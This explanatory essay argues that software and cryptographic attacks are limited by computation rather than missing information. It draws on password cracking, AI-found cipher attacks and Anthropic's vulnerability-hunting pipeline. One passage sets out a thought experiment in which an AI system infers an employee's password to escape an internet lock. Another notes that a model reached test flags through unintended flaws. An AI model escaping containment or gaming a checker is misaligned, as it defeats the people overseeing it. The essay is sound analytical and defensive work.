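# Why software and cyber problems are less limited by missing information than physical engineering

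## Missing information and hard computation as two kinds of difficulty

A problem can be hard because facts are missing or because a calculation is long. Nobody knows how a new alloy will hold up after ten years in seawater until somebody exposes a sample. This problem is *information-limited*, meaning that solving it requires facts about the world that no amount of thinking about the existing data would supply. A sudoku is *computation-limited*, meaning that the available data, in this case the printed digits, already determine the answer, and the obstacle is the length of the search.

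The difference matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because a smarter or faster reasoner finishes the sudoku sooner but still has to wait for the seawater result. A common claim is that problems in software and computer security are limited mostly by computation, while problems in laboratory science and hardware design are limited mostly by information. If that is right, growing machine intelligence should speed up work on code, including attacks on it, well before work on engines or medicines.

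The debate began over whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could carry out a plan in the physical world without trial and error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sketched such a plan in June 2022. *Contra EY*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that the plan relied on an unstated assumption that its inventions would work without the failed attempts human inventors need.

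### The two kinds in symbols

Let D stand for the data in hand, s for a possible state of the world, and P(s | D) for the probability of that state given the data. Suppose several states remain possible and they call for different actions. Then the most that any reasoner can achieve is

best chance of success = max over actions a of Σ P(s | D), summed over the states s in which a works.

Intelligence helps a reasoner get the probabilities right and find the best action. Once the reasoner has done both, more intelligence adds nothing, and only more data can improve its odds.

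Getting more data means running a trial, which is one attempt, on the real system or a copy, that shows whether an idea works. Claude Shannon's theory of information limits how much a trial can teach. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an outcome of probability P carries log(1/P) of information, and that entropy is the average over all outcomes. Entropy is highest when the outcomes are equally likely, so a trial with k possible outcomes yields at most log₂ k bits. That is one bit for a yes-or-no test and about 3.3 bits for a test with ten outcomes. Identifying one of N equally likely states takes log₂ N bits, so it requires at least log₂ N / log₂ k trials, however well the experimenter designs them.

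In a computation-limited problem, only one answer is compatible with D, so the answer is a function of D and the remaining work is to compute it. The difficulty depends on how many steps that takes. Better algorithms can reduce the number of steps, and faster machines can carry them out in less time.

In one problem from statistics, the size of a hidden group determines which kind of difficulty applies. Among a million people, a coin toss decides whether each pair is acquainted. A group is then picked at random and all its members are made acquainted with one another. A statistician who sees only the finished network must find the group. Wein's *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) gives the thresholds for n people. Below about 2 log₂ n, which is 40 for a million, groups of the same size turn up by chance and no procedure can identify the hidden one however long it runs, so finding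 a group of 30 is limited by missing information. Above 40, an exhaustive search succeeds, but the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n. The fast methods known in June 2025 needed a group of around √n, here 1,000, so finding a group of 200 is limited by computation. These thresholds are exact only in the limit of very large networks.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) defines the lower threshold as the point below which no algorithm can succeed, and the upper threshold as the point below which no *known* fast algorithm does. It warns that computational bounds "should always be approached with a critical eye". A new fast algorithm could move the upper threshold down, but not the lower one.

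A person who is stuck may not know whether they lack information or face a hard computation. Finzi and colleagues stress that Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To an observer with limited power, a long calculation can look exactly like missing information. For example, a good pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long stream of digits that looks like pure noise to anyone without the key. Their example in the other direction is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman play without learning from human games, because the rules implied everything it needed and computation could extract it. People can also measure what would take too long to calculate, such as some electronic properties of crystals. The two kinds of difficulty are defined here by what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could conclude from the data.

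### A password, with and without the data

There are 36⁸ (about 2.8 trillion) possible eight-character passwords made of lower-case letters and digits, so identifying one chosen at random takes about 41 bits of information.

Suppose an attacker has stolen the website's password file. Sites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse if the scrambling method is sound. The attacker hashes each candidate password until one matches the stolen hash. A typical hash is at least 128 bits long, so it is extremely unlikely that any two of the 2.8 trillion candidates share one. The stolen hash is therefore enough to identify the password, and the attacker only has to do the search. At 10 billion guesses a second, trying every candidate takes 282 seconds.

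Without the hash, the attacker has to use the live login page, which in this example allows ten guesses an hour. Trying every candidate at that rate would take about 32 million years. If the page allows only one guess in total, the chance of success is 1 in 2.8 trillion, however intelligent the attacker is.

The five minutes assume a fast hash, and real hashes vary enormously in speed. Gadget Review's *Gaming GPUs Can Crack Your Passwords In Minutes* cites the security company Kaspersky's figure of 219.5 billion guesses a second on a single RTX 5090 graphics card against MD5, an old and fast hash. Bcrypt is slow on purpose. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, maxdha (2025), a user of the forum for the cracking program hashcat, measured about 9,900 guesses a second on the same model of card, with bcrypt set to 1,024 rounds of scrambling.

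| What the attacker has | Speed of guessing | Time to try all 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 hash, one graphics card | 219.5 billion a second | 13 seconds |
| Fast hash, as in the example | 10 billion a second | 5 minutes |
| bcrypt hash, one graphics card | 9,900 a second | 9 years |
| Live login page | 10 an hour | 32 million years |

The first three rows show the same computation-limited problem with different amounts of computation required. Hive Systems (2026), a security firm that publishes a yearly table of cracking times, finds that cracking gets 20 to 25% faster every year. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the firm's estimate for a password of eight random letters, digits and symbols fell from 225 years in 2024 to 164 in 2025 and 132 in 2026. Better hardware does not change the limit of ten guesses an hour in the last row.

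A problem limited by computation rather than missing information can still be infeasible. If the password is lengthened to twenty random characters, the stolen hash still determines the password, but the search takes about 42 trillion years at 10 billion guesses a second.

The login page is slow partly because of the rate limit and partly because each reply carries so little information. A yes-or-no reply could in principle carry one bit, and the password's just over 41 bits would then take 42 guesses. But a random guess is almost certain to fail, so the reply carries only about 15 trillionths of a bit on average. If the page reported whether the true password comes earlier or later in alphabetical order than the guess, the attacker could halve the remaining possibilities each time and finish in 42 guesses, or just over four hours. If it reported whether each character in turn was right,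 288 guesses would be enough, which would take a little more than a day. Intelligence can therefore help a great deal even when information is scarce, by finding questions whose answers reveal more, but it still needs the answers.

In a thought experiment from the debate over AI takeover, an employee of an AI company sets a password of at most ten characters on the lock that keeps an AI system off the internet, then chats with the system for a week. The system has the chat log, a month of computing time and one guess. Because people rarely choose passwords at random, it can do far better than a random guess. Databases of leaked passwords show which patterns people favour, and the system can use every remark in the chat as evidence about the employee. If the employee seems to be a native English speaker, for example, English words become more likely and Polish ones less likely.

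However, the gains shrink quickly. An irritable reply is useful only if the system can estimate how much more likely it is to come from someone with one password than from someone with another, and the reply may have more to do with poor sleep than with the password. Even if the system finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, the chat contains almost nothing about that name if a previous owner chose it. The system's best option is then to guess the most common cat name. If one cat in a hundred has that name, the chance of success is one in a hundred, which is far better than one in 2.8 trillion, but the guess will probably still fail.

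The same partial knowledge is worth much more when an attacker can make more guesses. If it narrows the field to 10,000 equally likely candidates, trying them all at ten guesses an hour takes six weeks instead of 32 million years. Kaspersky's study of 231 million leaked passwords, as Gadget Review reports it, found that 48% could be cracked within a minute and 60% within an hour if the site used MD5. These figures don't show how likely a first guess is to succeed, and they are weaker evidence of human predictability than they seem, because they reflect short passwords and a fast hash as well as bad choices. At 219.5 billion guesses a second, an attacker can make 13 trillion guesses in a minute, enough to try every eight-character password of lower-case letters and digits more than four times.

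The thought experiment also depends heavily on its rules. A system that could ask the employee about childhood pets, or look for a bug in the lock's software, would have a different problem, and finding the bug might well be limited by computation.

### The claim about software at its strongest

A program's code is a finite text that determines what the program does. Anyone who has the code therefore has, apart from some details of the machine and its settings, every fact that bears on whether it contains a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use. Finding the flaw is a search problem, and so is writing an *exploit*, a working program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain some control. Each attempt takes few resources, and a copy on the attacker's own computer behaves like the one on the victim's, so the attacker can fail many times in private before using an exploit that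 works. No such text determines how a turbine blade will crack. Each test of a blade uses up metal and takes weeks, and simulations are least reliable under conditions that nobody has yet measured. On this argument, more intelligence or computing power produces results almost at once in software, but only as fast as experiments can be run in physical engineering.

The security researcher Sean Heelan came close to this position in January 2026, after experiments in which AI agents wrote exploits for a small JavaScript interpreter. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan expects that a group's ability to break into systems will soon be limited by how many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) it can use, rather than by how many hackers it employs. Heelan sets two conditions for this, which exploit writing meets: an AI agent must be able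 to search for solutions without human help, and it must have a fast and accurate way to verify them. In one test, the exploit had to make the interpreter open a network connection, which it could not normally do, so if the connection arrived, the exploit had worked. Heelan is less sure about operating inside a live network, where one wrong move can get the intruder thrown out and end the search.

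*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by Wei, makes a related argument about training. It proposes that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The best tasks have answers that everyone agrees on and that a machine can check in seconds, many at a time, with little noise and preferably with a graded score. Wei's example of a claim that is hard to verify is that a diet of bison and broccoli benefits the general population, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test. Wei also argues that digital progress has been faster than physical progress because iteration is faster. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is consistent with this argument. It reports that models match human experts in parts of mathematics and coding but are weaker where success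 is hard to judge.

Easy checks may therefore help software in two ways, by speeding up the search for a solution to a given problem and by helping to train better searchers. This makes the evidence harder to interpret. When an AI system does well at code and badly at, say, business strategy, the reason may be that code is limited by computation, or only that developers could train the system on code more easily.

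### Four questions to put to each case

How far the claim holds for a particular problem depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Can the person or AI working on the problem see the system in full?
2. What does a trial cost, in time, money and risk?
3. Is there an *automatic check*, a procedure that says at once and reliably whether a trial succeeded?
4. Do results on a copy carry over to the target?

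A copy that passes the last test is a *faithful copy*, meaning a duplicate or simulation that behaves enough like the target for results to carry over. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew up a similar list for training AI, which Willison (2025) reposted. On his list, a practice environment has to be resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt). These requirements cover the questions about repeating trials and checking results automatically. The other two questions matter more when somebody else owns the target, because the owner may hide parts of it and will not lend it out for practice.

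An attacker who has stolen the hash has all the information the search requires. Each guess takes a tiny fraction of a second, a program can check automatically whether it matches, and the recovered password opens the real account unless the owner has changed it. Guesses at the live login are also checked automatically, since the page accepts or refuses each password. But there the attacker cannot see the stored hash, each guess takes six minutes and may raise an alarm, and a copy of the page that the attacker built would not contain the password.

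### Amodei's five limits on intelligence

Another way to approach the subject is to ask what holds intelligence back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed an idea from economics for this in October 2024. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence may gain little where something else is scarce. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five such factors:

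- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take the time they take, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, other than by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
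- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy that computation requires.

A need for data means that information is missing. Chaos is mostly the same limitation in practice, because if errors double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires a starting measurement about a thousand times more precise. The speed of the outside world limits how quickly each trial can be run. Human constraints are different, since a law can hold up a project even after every technical question has been answered. In a reply to Amodei, the economist Tyler Cowen thought such constraints were more binding than Amodei does and therefore expected slower progress (Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*).

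Amodei's entry on the speed of the outside world complicates the claim about software, because it lists "even our existing software infrastructure" with hardware and materials science among the things that move slowly. The essay does not elaborate, but the login page is a fair illustration, since it is entirely software and responds only ten times an hour. Even if an attacker can copy and run some code at home, a system in service has rate limits, users and administrators that can slow the attacker down.

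Digital work can also lack information. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organizations, which limits how fast AI can progress. Ajeya Cotra, his partner in the dialogue, asks whether systems might learn enough general skill from games, code and simulations to need much less of that experience. Narayanan agrees that this is what to watch for.

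Amodei expects most of the limits to loosen over time, with only the laws of physics staying fixed. For example, AI that depends on animal experiments today might later develop a laboratory method that replaces them, or improve the clinical trial system.

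## Breaking ciphers

Codebreaking is closer to pure computation than almost any other practical problem. A cipher scrambles a message using a key, usually a long random number, so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern designers follow this principle by publishing their methods in full and inviting other experts to break them. An attacker therefore starts with a complete description of the cipher and lacks only the key.

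### Shannon's two kinds of secrecy

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon distinguished between ciphers that are secure because the attacker lacks the information needed to break them and those that are secure only because searching for the key takes too long.

The one-time pad belongs to the first group. Its key is random, as long as the message, and never used twice. Suppose the key is QCXJM, and each of its letters gives the distance to shift the matching letter of the message (A by 0, B by 1, and so on). NORTH then becomes DQOCT. An enemy who intercepts DQOCT and tries the key LCUJM will read SOUTH, and some other key will produce any other five-letter word. All the keys were equally likely, so the interception teaches the enemy nothing except the message's length:

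P(message | intercepted text) = P(message).

A computer of unlimited power could list every possible message and would have no reason to prefer one of them.

Shannon also proved that this protection requires at least as much secret key as there is information in the messages. Delivering that much key safely is awkward, so nearly everyone uses a short key for many messages, and the attacker soon has enough information to determine it. A letter of the alphabet could carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5. The 3.2-bit difference lets the attacker rule out wrong keys, because most of them turn the text into gibberish. With a random 128-bit key, only the correct key fits after about 128 / 3.2 = 40 letters of intercepted English, but the attacker still has to search for it.

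Public-key ciphers reveal even more information to an attacker. In RSA, one of the oldest, a user publishes the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. A number has only one set of prime factors, so the product determines the secret primes before anyone sends a message.

For a cipher with a short key, the answers to all four questions favour the attacker. The method is public, as is one of the keys in a system like RSA. Each trial is a quick calculation on the attacker's own machine and alerts nobody. A correct key is easy to recognise, and arithmetic gives the same result on every computer. The problem is like cracking a stolen password hash, but the search is much longer.

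### Halving the strength of a key

Cryptographers say that a cipher has 128 bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Each bit removed halves the work. Halving the number of bits reduces the work to its square root, so going from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The times below assume a trillion steps a second.

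| Steps | Time |
|---|---|
| 2³⁸ | 0.3 seconds |
| 2⁶⁴ | 7 months |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 billion years |
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 billion billion years |

These figures depend on the best *known* attack, so a new idea can move a cipher several rows up the table without anyone learning a new fact about the physical world.

AI systems had found such an idea by June 2026. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that a team of agents running the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly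 gave advice on project management.

Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would help an attacker who could find it, but nobody knew whether HAWK had one that could be found. The agents found one using the published design, the existing literature and their own calculations. One agent had dismissed the idea as infeasible before a second made it work.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic describes the general effect as halving the effective key size, although for this version the exponent fell by only about two fifths. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key length would restore the original security. But short keys were much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored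 With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessors but remains completely impractical, in part because the key's owner would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. The attack uses that many messages to shorten the calculation, since a handful would contain enough information to determine the key.

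The HAWK attack is much easier to check than the AES attack. A researcher can generate a random key and see whether the program recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, so people had to follow the argument. Anthropic reports that the model took a week to find the attack and that two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, draws the same contrast. Even in this field, then, researchers may have no automatic check for an attack that exists only on paper.

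### Factoring records without new mathematics

For six years the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits). Early reports were unsure whether Lu had used AI. Hall thought Lu had not (*What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*), while kjfriedo credited graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents (*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Either way, anyone could confirm the result with a single division.

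Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means that roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at once. Claude used a known factoring method, and its contribution was to adapt existing software to run on GPUs.

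An RSA key has far fewer bits of strength than bits of length, because factoring methods are much faster than trying every possible divisor. *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of an 862-bit key at about 74 bits. Websites typically use keys of at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site, estimated on 1 December that, with the best public method, a 2,048-bit number is 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At that ratio, factoring it would take about a trillion GPU-years, so better programming and more hardware will not be enough.

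Old 1,024-bit RSA keys are in more danger. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor these keys and to forge signatures made with them using less computation (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits and more were unaffected.

### The lattice papers and the December statement

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could factor RSA keys quickly, so the US standards agency NIST has chosen replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes lattices as high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard to navigate without one.

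On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal Claude model. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some problems of the kind that the two standards rely on. For a lattice whose components have size n, the number of steps grows roughly as n^(c log n), where c depends on the number of components. For large n, this grows far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible for any attack.

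The same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gave an outside panel of 21 experts' view that at n = 256, the size fixed by both standards, the attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to carry it out. A constant in the exponent can make an attack impractical even when its formula looks alarming. With logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) at n = 256 is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, which would be a serious threat. If the exponent is multiplied by a constant c = 16, the figure becomes 2¹⁰²⁴.

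CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and says the open question is whether improvements will make the real standards easier to break. However, Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure that makes the standards efficient.

Five days later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much easier attacks have become. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said the weaknesses are in the mathematics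 and "have always existed", so every cryptographer who had worked on these systems had the information needed to find them.

### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved that any cipher is secure, except for the one-time pad and a few related ciphers. People trust the rest because they assume that certain searches have no shortcut, and one of the best-known of these assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

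The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the n switches obeys the rule if at least one of those three is in its named position. The task is to decide whether any setting obeys every rule. There are 2ⁿ settings, and people had found faster methods than trying them all, but the work still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their hypothesis states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

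On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had found an algorithm that needs only about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)) steps, for some constant C.

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the total drops below 2^(cn) whatever c is. Anthropic posted a refutation of its own. An internal Claude model produced the core algorithm on 16 October, after 14 million tokens of output and with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

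Many theorems have the form "if ETH is true, this other problem takes at least so long". Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that these conclusions have lost their support but may still be true. Some famous problems are unaffected, including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities. It still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because rewriting it as 3-SAT creates too many switches. In cryptography, CIRG mentions attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's result, though they are only slightly faster than exponential.

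An algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than exponentially and still be too long for practical use. One that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for n = 10,000, or about 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. The new algorithm is much slower. With C set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, its formula gives about 2^10,240 steps at n = 10,000, more than the 2^10,000 needed to try every setting. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with OpenAI's own choices, the method differs from exhaustive search only for inputs with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules of the puzzle), which no computer could store. Programs that solve practical 3-SAT problems use other methods, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat them.

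The practical effect is therefore close to nil, but the episode matters for judging how far to trust such assumptions. A law of physics rests on measurements, whereas ETH rested on the failure of many able people to find a faster method, and one discovery was enough to disprove it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow conceded that nobody could be sure of the field's stronger assumptions but thought researchers unlikely to disprove them soon. The examples included a strong version of ETH, which was disproved along with it, and the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI *proved* that same month. Reasoning alone was enough to settle both questions.

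The refutation also shows why mathematics suits AI systems so well. OpenAI wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step follows from the ones before. This requires no experiment, so a proof can be developed and checked entirely on a computer. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the file is the one they meant, as Cryptography Engineering also stresses. Szeider examined OpenAI's formal statement and found it correct, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

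Understanding takes longer. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT began writing one that people could follow.

### Whether "computation-limited" means "soon solved"

The largest open question about computation is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the answer is yes, every cipher with a short key is breakable in principle. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours in late November that AI models were close to an answer, but the problem was still open on 3 December.

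In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says he believes that P and NP differ, but that neither a person nor a machine will prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every neural network of manageable size, and researchers have no good way to do that. AI's record so far is consistent with his view. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, which were under 10% of the problems it had given its AI, and that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being solved.

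If Fortnow is right that P and NP differ, no intelligence will be able to solve large instances of some computation-limited problems, because no fast algorithm for them exists. That would not prove any particular cipher safe, since a cipher might rely on easy cases of a hard problem. Fortnow also notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

A reader named Patrick replied under the post that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days. If so, being sure that AI will fail is like being sure that people would fail over several centuries. His example is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. It must once have looked hopeless, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler proposed it.

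Patrick has the better argument about confidence, and Fortnow's own record supports him. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity, Fortnow admitted that he had failed to foresee that AI would be finding proofs within five years, and he had given up predicting what it would prove next. But Patrick's argument is about how soon researchers will answer mathematical questions, and the answer may be that breaking a cipher really does take a long search. Intelligence can help researchers find a better attack sooner, but no attack can take less work than the minimum the mathematics allows, and for most ciphers nobody knows that minimum. The minimum for HAWK turned out to be lower than its designers thought. The public evidence shows no sign of a practical break of full AES or 2,048-bit RSA, though the unnamed weaknesses in the December statement make it harder to be sure which older systems are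 safe.

The one-time pad is the exception. Its security does not depend on how long a search takes, so no discovery can break a properly used pad. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also remain unbroken, but their security is less certain. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic told reporters that the new results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both schemes rely on.

Defenders also have an advantage, since each extra bit of strength doubles the attacker's work and usually adds little to the user's. But deploying a stronger cipher takes much longer than designing one, because people have to update every system that uses the old one. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to post-quantum standards to take several more years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An eavesdropper who has already copied messages can wait for a better algorithm, because those copies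 will keep their old encryption.

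## Finding flaws in published source code

Open-source developers publish their code for anyone to read, copy and run. Someone looking for a flaw in it, like someone attacking a published cipher, has every relevant fact about the target. Few people have had the skill and time to use that advantage fully, and serious flaws have survived for decades in code that anyone could read.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding such flaws, although the company had not trained it specifically for that. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including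 Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organizations and up to $100 million in free use.

### How Anthropic ran the tests

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple procedure:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a software enclosure with no connection to the internet or to other systems.
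2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet gets a 5.
3. The researchers start many agents in parallel, each on a different file, beginning with the highest rated. The prompt amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
4. Each agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. It finishes by reporting either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that triggers it.
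5. A last agent reads each report and discards flaws that are real but trivial.

The fourth step works well because the agents have a crash detector. Programs in older languages such as C manage their own memory, and a mistake can make them read or write outside the area set aside, often with no visible effect. The detector, AddressSanitizer, adds a check to each memory access and halts the program as soon as one goes out of bounds. The agent, or anyone who reruns the input, learns at once whether the agent's guess was right. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had produced 112 reports about the Firefox browser in this way, and all of them proved to be real bugs.

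*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan of nearly 6,000 files that produced 112 reports. They included 22 recognised vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity, and some of the rest had no bearing on security. The detector shows that a flaw is real in the narrow sense that the program misused its memory, but people still have to decide whether that matters.

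The searches were cheap. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine from anywhere on the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, cost about $10,000.

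Writing a working exploit is harder than finding a flaw, and the new model made a much bigger difference here. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. But the Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage when part of the browser fails, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over a real user's computer by itself.

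Exploits can also be checked automatically. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two sets of tests from universities. ExploitBench contains 41 old flaws in the JavaScript engine that Chrome uses, and a program scores each attempt with no human or AI judge. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. ExploitGym contains 898 old flaws, and the model must fetch a secret string that it can reach only by breaking in. With two hours for each flaw and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview fetched the string through a different flaw from the intended one. Checking only for the string would have counted those as successes, so the researchers added an AI judge to find them.

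Smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, suit this kind of search particularly well. Their code is usually public, a local simulation can reproduce the live system, and the amount of money an exploit moves measures its success. In one test, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in simulation, taking $35 million.

Results on a copy do not always carry over to the target machine. Carlini and colleagues expect that compiling the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) with different settings would break the details of some of their exploits. Attackers who don't know the target's settings are therefore limited by missing information. If they do know them, they can build a matching copy and adjust the exploit in private.

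### Why the search is long

If the source code determines everything a program can do, it may seem odd that experts overlooked a flaw in OpenBSD for 27 years. The reason is the number of things a program can do. A branch is a point where the program takes one of two routes depending on its input. Forty independent branches in a row give

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion possible paths.

At a thousand runs a second, trying each path once would take 35 years, and each additional branch doubles the time. Programmers call this path explosion. A loop that can repeat any number of times makes the number of paths unlimited. Even running every path once might miss a flaw, because the same path can be safe for one input value and crash for another.

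Testers do not need to try every path, since most flaws depend on only a few branches. Suppose a flaw appears whenever three particular branches go a particular way, and each branch behaves like a coin toss. Then one random run in eight will reveal it. If the flaw depends on 30 branches, only about one run in a billion will. Testing therefore finds simple flaws early, and those that remain in well-tested code mostly need an unusual combination of circumstances. The OpenBSD flaw needed two mistakes together, one normally harmless and the other in code that the program seemed unable to reach.

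An analyst might hope to avoid running the program at all, by writing a tool that reads any code and says whether it is safe. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such tool can always be right. Rice's theorem covers every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or that none have. For crashes, the argument goes as follows:

- Suppose a checker could always say whether a program will crash.
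- Take any program P that never crashes by itself, and write a second program that runs P, waits for it to finish, and then crashes on purpose.
- The second program crashes if P eventually finishes, and otherwise it never does.
- The checker could therefore say whether P will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

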